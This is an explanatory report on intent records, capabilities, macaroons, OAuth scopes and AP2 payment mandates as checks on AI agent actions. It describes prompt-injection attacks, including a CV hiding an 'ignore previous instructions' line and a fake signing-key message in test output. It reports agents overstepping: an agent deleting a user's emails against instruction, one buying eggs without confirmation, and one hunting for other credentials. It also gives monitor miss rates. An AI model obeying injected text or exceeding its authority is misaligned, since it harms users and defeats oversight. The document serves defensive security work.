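# Pre-committed intent records as a check on the actions of AI agents

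## What an intent record is and which failures it can catch

An intent record is a statement of what a person authorizes an AI agent to do. The person fixes it before the agent starts work, and separate software compares it with each action the agent attempts. It can be a spending limit, a signed order, a list of files the agent may open, or a complete plan. The idea comes from computer security, where engineers have long separated the program that does the work from the mechanism that decides what it may do. It matters more now that agents spend money, send mail and delete files without a person watching each step.

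Suppose someone asks an agent to order the week's groceries from a named shop for less than $80. An intent record fixes the shop, the spending limit, the delivery address and the card to charge, all of which the shopper can decide before the agent begins. It leaves the agent to make the choices that have to wait until it has seen what is in stock, such as which rice to buy, whether to replace the eggs if the shop has run out, and whether faster delivery is worth the fee.

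### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

In this report, an agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools such as a browser, a mail client or a payment service. The model only produces text. When that text has the form of a tool call, the software around the model carries it out. A tool call consists of a tool's name and its arguments, which is also the definition in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026). The last step of the grocery errand might be a call to a "place order" tool, with the shop, the basket, the address and the total as its arguments.

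Before making that call, the agent reads product pages, reviews and emails, much of it written by strangers. Prompt injection is text in such content that steers the agent away from what its user wants. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025) gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. A product description could contain a similar hidden instruction for the grocery agent.

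David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection. A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, and nothing in the model separates instructions from data. Engineers removed a similar weakness from databases by making the database treat certain input as data whatever it contained, but language models have no obvious place to put that separation. In June 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault) reported that Ariel Fogel of the software-security group OWASP still considered prompt injection an "unresolved problem". David C advises treating the model as a confused deputy, a privileged program that outsiders can trick into misusing its privileges. He recommends limiting its actions with ordinary deterministic code, and an intent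 record can supply the limits for that code to enforce.

### The four parts of an intent record

The arrangement has four parts: a person who authorizes, the record itself, an out-of-band channel, and a checker.

The person must have the right to grant the permissions in the record. A shopper can authorize a charge to their own card but not to a neighbour's. The person's wishes also count only as far as they state them. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) distinguishes expressed intent (the request in the user's words), inferred intent (what software takes those words to mean) and authorized intent (the part of that interpretation that standing permissions allow). Part of what the person wants can be lost at each step.

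Software must be able to compare the record with an action. Zhu and Wang use short-lived certificates that list the permitted kinds of action, the resources those actions may touch and the largest effect they may have. In one of their examples, a user asks for a new entry for yesterday with the amount 23.50. The certificate permits a single draft entry with that date and amount, so a call to enter 2350 fails. For the groceries, the fields might be a shop identifier, a maximum total, an address and an expiry date.

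Out-of-band means that the person makes and stores the record through a channel that neither the agent nor the content it reads can change. An incident from February 2026 shows what can happen without such a record. Summer Yue, director of AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its conversation history and lost the instruction in the process, according to Yue's account, which Willison (2026) reproduces on his weblog. The agent began deleting emails, and when messages from her phone did not stop it, she ran to the computer to stop it by hand. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails. The instruction could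 be lost without any attack because it existed only in the agent's working memory, which the agent itself edits.

Digital signatures are a common way to protect a record that has to be sent between systems. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of fixed length, and changing the document will almost certainly change the string. The signer's software hashes the document, then transforms the hash with a private key that only the signer holds to produce the signature. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, as IEEE's *Digital signatures* explains. According to NIST's *digital signature*, a valid signature establishes who signed and that the data has not changed since. If the shopper's phone signs a limit of $80 and the agent edits it to $800, the signature no longer verifies. AP2, an open protocol for payments by agents, relies on signed limits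 of this kind. A signature is not essential if the budget is stored on a server where the agent has no write access.

The checker compares each action with the record. It suspends each tool call, works out what the call would do, and either lets it run or blocks it and returns a reason, so that the agent can try something else. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes checkers that examine a call's arguments as well as its name, and some that also trace where an argument's value came from. A checker should treat an address from the shopper's profile differently from one taken from a product page.

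### Safeguards that resemble an intent record

A confirmation prompt asks for consent at the moment of action, but it can fail when it depends on the agent to trigger it. In 2025 a reporter asked Operator, an early web-browsing agent from OpenAI, to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Operator bought a dozen for $31.43 with a card saved on a delivery site, according to The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025). OpenAI had designed it to ask before any purchase, but it did not. A record that allowed searching but not spending would have stopped the order at the checkout, whatever had led the agent there. Even when prompts do appear, people get used to clicking yes. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code for Pro* (2026).

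A log is written too late to prevent the action it records, and it is only as reliable as whoever writes it. Operator reported the egg purchase, with a total of $19.68, only after making it. A plan that the agent can rewrite has the same defect as Yue's instruction. Many agents keep a to-do list and revise it as they work, which helps them finish tasks, but any injected text that diverts the agent can also change the list.

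Intent records are hardest to distinguish from monitors that look for suspicious behaviour. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, uses a language model to judge each risky tool call. Anthropic gives the model the user's messages and the call itself but withholds the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade the model to approve the call. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls by staff and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. In one case, a user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the monitor treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code.

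Auto mode consults the user's words, but it has to infer their limits afresh for each call. An intent record fixes the limits beforehand, and the checker refuses whatever falls outside them. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) recommended this default, advising designers to grant access only by explicit permission. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 deployed agent systems as of April 2026 and counted none that checked actions against the user's original request, although sixteen let users configure boundaries such as permitted folders and fifteen asked for approval during the work. One reason may be that users would have to do the extra work of stating permissions. The count of zero is debatable, because auto mode comes close to making such a check.

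### The argument for intent records

The case for intent records rests on four premises:

1. The record matches what the user wants.
2. Neither the agent nor the content it reads can alter the record.
3. Every consequential action passes the checker.
4. Nothing deceives the checker.

The agent can therefore do no more harm than the record permits. None of the premises requires the agent to be honest, competent or free of injected instructions, which makes the approach attractive given the current state of defenses against prompt injection. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing such rules, is explicitly designed to block forbidden calls even when the agent proposes them deliberately.

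If the record can't be altered and a checker that isn't deceived covers every path by which the agent can act, the agent can't act outside the record. This is useful only if the record matches what the user wants. A record that permits any purchase at any price can be correctly signed and fully enforced without protecting anyone.

Matching actions to an intent record is difficult because people leave things out. *Agenra* acknowledges that a checker cannot enforce a rule missing from its policy, so if a shopper never mentions a nut allergy, an order containing nuts goes through. Wang, Li and Tian object more strongly to using the user's request as the record, because "Fix this bug" sets almost no boundaries and "Read the file and follow its instructions" authorizes whatever an attacker has put in the file.

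The agent must be unable to change both the record and any data the record refers to. If the grocery record permits delivery to "my home address" and the agent can edit the address book, the agent can send the food elsewhere and the signature will still verify. *Agenra* similarly warns that a compromised directory can return a wrong address even when the checker follows its lookup rule correctly.

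The requirement that every action pass the checker is part of the classic concept of a reference monitor. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) restates that concept as a mechanism that mediates every security-relevant access, that nothing can bypass or tamper with, and that is small enough for people to evaluate. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) puts its monitor at the point where the agent calls its tools. *Kairos* (2026) objects that a monitor there checks only the actions the agent declares, and argues for watching all of the machine's input and output. If a grocery agent has both an order tool and a browser logged in to the shop, a check on the order tool misses purchases made through the browser.

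Ordinary code that checks a price against a spending limit is hard to deceive, and a language model doing the same check is easier. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) argues that a rule written into the agent's prompt cannot work as a check, because it arrives in the same input as the untrusted text it should control. Moving the check to a second model outside the agent helps, but that model still receives text that the agent controls. Code can also miss failures because it relies on the numbers it receives, so a $79 order that starts an undisclosed weekly subscription would pass an $80 limit.

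Zhu and Wang state the argument as a theorem. Let G(u) be an independent statement of what the request u authorizes, and let ê be the effect that the gateway, their checker, predicts for a call. They assume that every call passes through the gateway, that the certificate permits nothing outside G(u), and that the real effect e never exceeds the prediction, so e ≤ ê. Then the real effect of every call that runs stays inside G(u). To prove this, they note that the gateway runs a call only if the certificate permits ê. A certificate that permits an effect also permits any smaller one, so it permits e, and G(u) permits everything the certificate does. If the certificate is too broad or the prediction too low, there remains a much weaker guarantee that the agent stays within the permissions its credentials already carried. In the shopper example, those permissions cover anything the saved card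 will pay for.

### Excess authority and false refusal

Let W be the set of actions the user would accept and R the set of actions the record permits. The two sets rarely coincide. Excess authority is R ∖ W, the actions the record permits but the user would refuse. False refusal is W ∖ R, the actions the user would accept but the checker blocks. Zhu and Wang's condition on certificates amounts to R ⊆ W, with G(u) standing in for W, so it allows no excess authority. An attacker in full control of the agent can choose the worst action in R ∖ W, so how bad that action is matters more than how many actions the set contains.

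The grocery order shows how the two quantities change. Each row below adds one limit to those in the row above, except the last row, which replaces them.

| Record | Permits, though the shopper would refuse | Blocks, though the shopper would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Named shop, under $80 | $79 of energy drinks, sent to a stranger | A complete basket at $81 |
| Shopper's own address only | $79 of energy drinks, sent home | The same $81 basket |
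| Staple foods only, at most three of each | Three bottles of olive oil at $26 each | A fourth tin of tomatoes |
| One exact basket at exact prices | Almost nothing | The same basket after eggs go up ten cents |

Narrowing a record can never add excess authority or remove a false refusal. It avoids adding false refusals only when every action it removes lies outside W. Fixing the address adds almost none, because this shopper never wanted the food sent anywhere else. Fixing the prices does add some, as do most limits that really restrict what the agent buys. An action here also has to include what came before it, or else ten separate orders of $79 would all fit the record.

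Tests show the same tradeoff. Zhu and Wang ran language models through their gateway in 306 trials and recorded no unsafe action that was carried out. But in 9% to 27% of cases, depending on the setup, the gateway accepted an unsafe proposal as a draft awaiting review. They could prevent this by tightening the certificates, but the system then completed substantially less of the legitimate work.

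*Intent Contracts* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from making the checker stricter without changing the user's request. An agent received 96 requests for computer maintenance, such as cancelling jobs or restarting services, and a second model approved or refused each command. When the second model saw only the user's words and the command, 10 runs made an unauthorized change and 76 left work unfinished. When it also saw the agent's stated goal and a quotation from the user that code had verified, unauthorized changes fell to 2 runs, but the number of runs that left work unfinished rose to 87. Part of the improvement came from the agent doing less. According to *Kairos*, the general reason is that when nobody can specify intent in advance, a checker that can only answer yes or no has to err towards blocking legitimate work or towards letting attacks through.

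### Injection, misunderstanding and overreach

An agent can depart from its user's wishes because someone injected instructions, because it misunderstood the user, or because it did more than the user asked. Anthropic's list of causes also includes a model pursuing its own goal. For an intent record, this case resembles injection, because in both the agent may be looking for the most damaging action that will pass the check.

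Intent records work best against injection when the attacker wants something far from the user's task. In one of Zhu and Wang's examples, a user asks for a summary of an attachment that contains an order to export all records. The certificate is based only on the user's message and doesn't permit exports, so the call fails even if the model fully accepts the injected instruction. A record doesn't block an attack that needs only permitted actions. For example, a supplier could plant text in a product page to make the agent choose its overpriced coffee, and the purchase would be allowed as long as the basket stayed under $80.

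The evidence is least encouraging for honest misunderstandings. Many of the maintenance requests used a term for the target system that did not appear in the system itself, so Wang, Zhu and colleagues ran the 96 prompts again with that term explained. Of the runs that changed anything, between 40% and 49% changed a wrong object, and the agent without a checker was at the bottom of that range. All the errors came from requests that described a range of objects, like "my stale jobs for ticket range 48xx", and none came from requests that gave an exact identifier or pointed to a single one of the user's tickets.

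In the strictest design, the agent had no tools. It had to name its targets and quote the user before a second model would write the command. The quotations were genuine and the targets were named precisely, but they were the wrong targets in 29 of 64 runs. The second model could not see the system, so it could not tell whose jobs were stale. Adding an instruction to decline when in doubt made no difference (30 wrong runs out of 96, against 29 before), presumably because a precise record with a genuine quotation gives little cause for doubt. A record can catch a misunderstanding only if it specifies the thing that was misunderstood. If it repeats the user's vague phrase, the checker is left with the same ambiguity.

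Overreach falls in between. In one incident Anthropic logged, an agent hit a login error and began searching files for other credentials it might use. The same researchers tested a milder version by adding a harmless extra request to the agent's copy of the user's message but not to the checker's copy. None of the extra work got through when the agent had to submit contracts or when a reviewer approved its commands. Code rejected every contract that quoted the added sentence, since the user had never written it. The user's task was completed in 27 of 30 runs when the second model could carry out the authorized part of a step and drop the rest, but in 16 of 30 when it could only accept or refuse a whole command. The researchers wrote these small tasks themselves, and the agent was not trying to get around anything.

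Overreach like that in the test is easy to spot because the user never asked for the extra work in any form. Much overreach is harder to spot. The $31.43 that Operator spent on eggs included a $3 tip and a $3 priority delivery fee that nobody had requested. The checker would have allowed both charges on the grocery order, which had a ceiling of $80.

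## Capabilities: permissions that name what they may be used on

An intent record can be a set of permissions, each for one particular thing, such as a calendar, a folder or an email address. Computer scientists call such a permission a capability. The usual explanation of why programs need capabilities comes from a 1970s failure, not involving AI, that Norm Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* (1988).

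### The compiler that overwrote a billing file

Hardy's story took place at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers shared a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. A customer could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. Tymshare's staff had changed the compiler to collect statistics on how people used the programming language. The statistics file was in a system directory called SYSX, so the staff gave the compiler a licence to write to files there.

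The company's billing records were also in SYSX. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The obvious fixes don't work well. The compiler could refuse any file in SYSX, but some people had a legitimate reason to send output there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare added a command that let a program state which of its two authorities it was using, and soon found that some programs needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote out the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

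Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had the customer's authority to write debugging output and the company's authority to write statistics, but it could not specify which to use for a given file. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, the term David C applies to language models, because it used one party's authority on something another party had named. The underlying condition is ambient authority, which *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) defines as an arrangement in which naming a resource is enough to act on it.

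An agent that holds its user's whole login has ambient authority over everything in the account. Suppose a user asks for a summary of unread mail, and one message contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the agent obeys, it uses the user's authority to send mail to an address the stranger supplied. The mail service sends it because the login and the address are both valid. This is harder to prevent than the compiler's mistake, because a language model receives the user's request and the stranger's text as one input. In the compiler, a programmer could find the line that wrote statistics and the line that wrote debugging output, and treat them differently.

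Common software for building agents leaves this problem to the developer. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose an agent's tools. But by default, none of them checks whether the user authorized a particular call and its arguments, so an agent with a payment tool can pay anyone.

### Putting the name and the permission together

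Researchers at MIT proposed capabilities in 1966. In their design, every running computation had a list of capabilities, each of which pointed to one object and listed what the computation could do with it, such as read, write or run it. Saltzer and Schroeder later defined a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may access the object named on it. Writing down a name, as the Tymshare customer did, doesn't create a capability.

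With capabilities, the compiler would receive one ticket from the company for the statistics file and another from the customer for the debugging output. A customer with no right to write to the billing file could not give the compiler a ticket for it. The compiler would use the ticket supplied for each file, so it would not need to work out whose authority to use.

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call this property "no designation without authority". They contrast it with the more common access control list, which records who may use each resource. Administrators have to keep these lists up to date, so in practice the lists name people rather than individual running programs. Every program a person starts then gets that person's full access, and so does an agent that logs in as its user.

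Miller and colleagues argue, against some critics, that access given through a capability can be withdrawn after a program holds it. The giver can hand over access to a forwarder, a small program that passes requests on to the real resource. When the giver shuts off the forwarder, the receiver still holds a capability, but it no longer reaches the resource. A user could give an agent access to a calendar this way and end that access when the errand is finished.

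Capabilities are useful mainly because they make it practical to grant very little access. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege is that a program should have only the privileges its job requires. The broader goal of least authority also limits what a program can get others to do. An agent that can't edit the payroll itself still has authority over it if it can instruct another agent that can. Agents do not reliably limit themselves to the tools they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

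### Macaroons: tokens that a holder can only narrow

Attenuation means narrowing a permission before passing it on. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduces a token that any holder can attenuate without contacting the service that issued it. The token uses HMAC, a hash function that takes a secret key as well as a message. Nobody can compute the result without the key or work out the key from the result.

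Suppose a user wants an agent to read one calendar until 18:00. The calendar service has a secret key K, which it never shares. It creates a random identifier, computes the first signature s0, and sends both to the user's phone. The phone then adds three restrictions, using each signature as the key for the next:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  identifier)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "calendar = work")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "operation = read")
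s3 = HMAC(s2, "time < 18:00")
```

The agent receives the identifier, the text of the three restrictions and s3, but none of the earlier signatures. When it sends a request, the service starts from K, repeats the four calculations and compares its result with s3. If they match, the service checks the request against each restriction. A request at 17:30 to list the day's meetings succeeds. A request to move a meeting fails because the token allows only reading, and any request at 18:05 fails because the time limit has passed.

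The agent would need s2 to remove the time limit, and it can't recover s2 from s3. To change "read" to "write", it would need s1. It can still add a restriction by computing s4 = HMAC(s3, "event = budget review"), which gives it a token for a single meeting that it can pass to another agent. Adding "time < 20:00" wouldn't extend the 18:00 limit, because the service requires every restriction to hold. These limits work only if the agent never gets s0, since anyone who has s0 has unrestricted access. The phone therefore has to add the restrictions out-of-band.

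Anyone who steals a macaroon can use it, although restricting it to one network address or a lifetime of a few seconds reduces the risk. The issuer can also require fresh proof from another service, for example that the user is still logged in. Only the service that holds K can verify an ordinary macaroon, whereas anyone with the public key can verify a digital signature. Madden (2024) adds that macaroons have no formal standard, which makes them a riskier choice for developers. Narrowed permissions are used more widely than macaroons themselves, including in open payment mandates and in session keys on blockchains.

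### OAuth scopes and RFC 9396

Most online services grant access through a different system, OAuth. When someone connects an application to a Google account, the application sends them to Google's login page. After they consent, Google gives the application a token, so the application never sees the password. Each token has one or more scopes, and each scope allows a set of operations that the service chose in advance. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends starting with minimal scopes and requesting more when needed, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026).

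A scope usually allows much more than a single task needs. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gmail has 10 scopes for 79 operations. The paper also examined the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services and found that six requested more access than their listed functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector advertised only reading mail, which needed 32 operations, but its scopes allowed 50, including changing and deleting mail. ChatGPT's calendar connector requested access to 12 operations and needed 5.

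RFC 9396, a 2023 extension to OAuth, lets an application request a structured permission instead of a scope. The request contains one or more objects, each with a type, and the service that defines the type decides the object's other fields. For example, Google's read-only calendar scope covers every calendar the user can open. A service that adopted RFC 9396 could define a calendar type with fields for the calendar, the permitted action and the time limit. A bank could define a payment type with fields for the amount, the currency and the recipient's account, and show their values to the customer before issuing a token.

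This allows much the same detail as the macaroon but requires more of the service, which must define the fields, enforce them and explain them on the consent screen. An application that wants to pass on a narrower permission normally has to ask the authorization server for a new token, whereas the holder of a macaroon can add a restriction without asking the server. Neither format helps the user choose the limits. Few users would fill in a form with a calendar, an action and an expiry time before every errand, so researchers have built systems that derive the permission from the task.

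### Deriving permissions from the task

Progent, from Shi, He and colleagues (2025), uses a language model to write the rules from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent reads any outside content. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under stated conditions on its arguments, and ordinary code then blocks any call that no rule allows. If a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice, the first rules allow only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent mail to be posted to Slack, so the agent needs more tools.

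At that point the model proposes a new policy. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. If A(P′) ⊆ A(P), the new policy P′ allows nothing new, and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise P′ widens the agent's permissions and needs approval. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, compares the two sets, so a model deceived by an attacker can't add a permission without approval.

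Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with injected instructions. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent still completed about as many of its tasks. On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The researchers automatically approved every widening of the policy in these tests, to imitate a careless user, so the approval step contributed little to the low figures. Much of the reduction came from the model's first policy, which cut the success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5% even when no later changes were allowed. The researchers also left out two attacks that steered the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, so the 1.0% does not cover attacks of that kind.

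MiniScope replaces the model's judgment with a calculation. The agent submits a plan, and MiniScope looks up which OAuth scopes would allow each call in it. Choosing among them is not trivial, because 24 of Google Calendar's 37 operations are each allowed by more than one scope. MiniScope considers every set of scopes that covers the whole plan and picks the one with the smallest total, adding up the number of operations each scope allows. The user then refuses these scopes or grants them once, for the session, or permanently.

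Zhu and colleagues generated requests for ten real applications and compared the permissions MiniScope chose with those chosen by five language models. When a request involved several applications, GPT-5's choices allowed 12% more operations than MiniScope's on average, and those of Qwen3-30B, an open model, allowed more than twice as many. MiniScope increased running time by 1% to 6%. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it needed confirmation for 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. The tests did not measure how many attacks the permissions stopped.

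CapScope, from Bouras and colleagues, gives different permissions to different agents working on the same task. A model reads the developer's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents, and proposes a maximum set of permissions. Ordinary code checks the proposal and freezes it. When the main agent delegates a step, the code gives the sub-agent only permissions within that maximum.

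The researchers illustrate the benefit with an attack hidden in a test's output. A developer asks for a bug fix, and the output contains a message that a signing key has changed and that someone should paste the new one into a source file. The new key belongs to the attacker. A single policy for the whole task has to allow edits to source files, because fixing the bug requires one. Under CapScope, the agent that runs the tests can't edit source files. A different agent, which doesn't run the tests, makes those edits.

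The experiment used five small Python projects, each with one bug, and five places to hide the injected text. Three trials of every combination gave 75 runs under each arrangement.

| Permissions | Runs with a successful attack | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient authority | 47 | 72 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 s |
| One policy for the task, shared by all agents | 33 | 68 | 194 s |
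| Separate permissions for each agent (CapScope) | 3 | 68 | 316 s |

The list of forbidden actions hardly helped, because the attacks used ordinary operations that nobody would think to forbid. CapScope did not make the model harder to deceive. The agents still attempted the injected action in 34 of the 75 runs, and they often retried after a refusal, which accounts for some of the extra time. The projects were tiny and the researchers used only one model, so the ranking of the four arrangements is more informative than the exact rates.

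### Permission to write says little about what to write

If a user lets an agent send mail only to her accountant, an injected instruction can no longer make it send her inbox to a stranger, but can still make it put a false account number in the message or attach a medical letter. Progent's own example has this gap, because its rule for Slack fixes the recipient but accepts any text. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent also does not stop attacks on the agent's written answers, since it checks only tool calls. Shi and colleagues accept that limit.

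Fixing the recipient still prevents the outcome most attackers want, which is private data reaching an address they control. A rule can also constrain text with a predictable form. Progent can require an argument to match a pattern, which would work for an invoice number but not for a paragraph of advice. For free text, the checker needs a record of where the words came from. Systems such as CaMeL track this, and Bouras and colleagues suggest combining such tracking with their permissions. This tracking could keep the medical letter out of the message, but it would not detect a false sentence that the agent composed from permitted sources, so the user would still have to read the draft.

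### Harmless permissions can combine into a leak

Reading a private folder and posting on a public forum are each harmless alone, but an agent that can do both can publish the folder's contents. Bouras and colleagues state that CapScope does not prevent this. The Progent test on AgentDojo also left this possible, because it let every agent use non-sensitive tools that only read data. The two permissions can also belong to different agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes analysing a company's agents before deployment to find permissions that become dangerous when combined.

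One response is to forbid the combination. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* includes such prohibitions alongside limits based on the agent's role and current task. But many ordinary jobs need the pair of permissions a cautious administrator would ban. Answering email, for example, requires both reading private messages and sending text to other people. A less restrictive rule would withdraw the right to post publicly once the agent has opened the private folder, but the checker would then have to track what the agent has done.

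Splitting the permissions between agents helps less with leaks than with unwanted edits, because an agent that reads a secret can include it in its report, and the agent that receives the report may be able to post it. Old permissions add to the problem, since an agent may still hold access from a task it finished hours ago. *CreepScope* (2026) therefore distinguishes checking each call from keeping privileges minimal over time. Expiry is a fairly simple remedy. CapScope starts every session with no permissions, and MiniScope discards session permissions when the session ends, though a user who clicks "always allow" loses this protection.

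### When a model writes the policy

A checker enforces whatever permissions it is given, including mistaken ones. In two of CapScope's failed repairs, the model had left out the right to edit source files, so the checker blocked the fix the developer wanted. Bouras and colleagues also describe permissions that were too broad, such as write access to a whole directory when the step needed only one file. In most of the attacks that got past Progent on ASB, the policy model had allowed tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

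The best argument for these systems is that the model writes the first policy before it reads anything from an attacker. Its errors at that stage are accidents, which help an attacker only if one happens to be useful. This is much better than letting the attacker choose the error, although someone who studies the same model could learn which mistakes it tends to make. The argument also weakens as soon as the policy depends on later text. All three successful attacks on CapScope came through a project instruction file that the agent loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues explain that injected text can influence how the main agent describes a subtask, and therefore which permissions the sub-agent receives, though never beyond the frozen maximum.

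MiniScope avoids errors in choosing scopes, but it takes the plan from an untrusted agent. In one example, an email tells the agent to delete the message after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope correctly calculates that the plan needs full access to Gmail. Only the user can notice that something is wrong. The calculation also may not have a single right answer. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes that the MiniScope paper does not discuss whether its optimum is unique. If one scope allows reading every calendar and another allows reading and editing a single calendar, both permit the agent to read that calendar, and neither is smaller than the other. Counting operations favours the first, but a user with a confidential calendar might prefer the second.

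Human review can catch errors of both kinds. No attack on AgentDojo succeeded when a reviewer checked Progent's first policy and every later widening, but the researchers assumed a security-conscious reviewer, who would never allow payments to arbitrary recipients and rejected every malicious address. Users of Claude Code, however, approve nearly every prompt they see, so review does little good if it is constantly required. Progent requires it less often, since only 6% of its policy updates on AgentDojo widened permissions, and people may read rare requests more carefully.

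## Payment mandates: signing the limits of a purchase in advance

Progent and CapScope check an agent's calls in software that runs alongside the agent. The shop that receives an order and the bank that issued the card can't see that software, so they need evidence that comes with the order. A mandate is a signed statement of what an agent may buy or pay for. The companies handling the purchase compare it with the order before any money moves.

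In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a detailed public design for mandates. Its designers share David C.'s pessimism about prompt injection. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent it, and treats every language model involved in a purchase as a potential attacker.

Version 0.2 of Google's AP2, from April 2026, has two types of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. Either can be open, setting limits on a future purchase, or closed, authorizing one exact purchase. Many guides describe the first version's scheme, since replaced, which had an intent mandate for the user's rules, a cart mandate for a particular basket and a payment mandate for the payment companies. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* gives the example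 of a user who sets rules for buying concert tickets in an intent mandate, so that the agent can produce the cart mandate later without the user.

### Five roles and two modes

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work of a purchase among five roles.

| Role | What it does |
|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds products, builds the order and presents the mandates |
| Trusted surface | Shows the user a mandate and obtains consent before anyone signs it |
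| Credential provider | Holds the card, as a digital wallet does, and checks that the agent may charge it |
| Merchant | Sells the goods and checks that the agent may buy these items |
| Merchant payment processor | Takes the payment for the merchant and checks that it belongs to this order |

The trusted surface has to be a screen run by ordinary code. The merchant, the credential provider and the processor may use language models to communicate, but ordinary code must do all their checking. One company can take several or all of the five roles. A technology company might supply the agent, the approval screen and the wallet, and the user would then depend on that company to keep them separate.

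In the first mode, the user is present at the checkout. The agent fills a basket, and the user approves that exact basket and payment on the trusted surface. This produces two closed mandates, which the agent only has to deliver. AP2 acknowledges that an ordinary online checkout could often do the same job.

In the second mode, the user is absent when the agent buys. The user first approves a set of limits, which become two open mandates. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it writes the closed mandates and signs them with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies then check the agent's closed mandates against the user's open ones.

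### Signing for a pair of sneakers

AP2's worked example uses the second mode. A user wants one pair of limited-edition gold sneakers in women's size 9, from a shop called Demo Merchant, for no more than $200. The agent has an hour to buy them. It drafts two open mandates, which AP2's *Checkout Mandate* and AP2's *Payment Mandate* define:

```
Open checkout mandate              Open payment mandate
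---------------------              --------------------
merchant: Demo Merchant            payee: Demo Merchant
item: gold sneaker, women's 9      amount: 0 to 20000 cents, USD
quantity: 1                        reference: hash of the open
                                     checkout mandate
agent's public key                 agent's public key
valid for 3,600 seconds            valid for 3,600 seconds
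```

The protocol doesn't specify how the agent turns the user's words into these limits. If the agent writes $2,000 instead of $200, the user has to notice on the trusted surface. The purchase then goes through five steps:

1. The user approves the limits, and the trusted surface has both open mandates signed.
2. The agent puts the sneakers in a basket. Demo Merchant signs a checkout that lists one pair for $199.
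3. The agent writes a closed payment mandate for $199 and a closed checkout mandate for this basket, and signs both.
4. The credential provider checks the open and closed payment mandates. If they pass, it issues a payment token, which stands in for the card number.
5. The merchant receives the token with the open and closed checkout mandates, checks the mandates, and asks its processor to take the payment.

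At the end, the merchant and the processor each return a signed receipt stating whether their part succeeded.

The signature in step 1 can come from either of two keys. AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes one arrangement in which an outside issuer, such as a bank, vouches for a key that signs for the user. In the other, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key after the user approves. The sneaker example uses the company's key, so the merchant has to trust the company's word that the user agreed. The company must keep the agent from reading the key or using it without the trusted surface. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could write its own limits, and the signatures would look valid.

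The checkout hash connects the payment to the basket. The agent hashes the checkout that the merchant signed in step 2 and puts the result in both closed mandates. If anyone changes the price by a cent, the hash no longer matches. The credential provider can use the hash to identify the order without learning what the user is buying.

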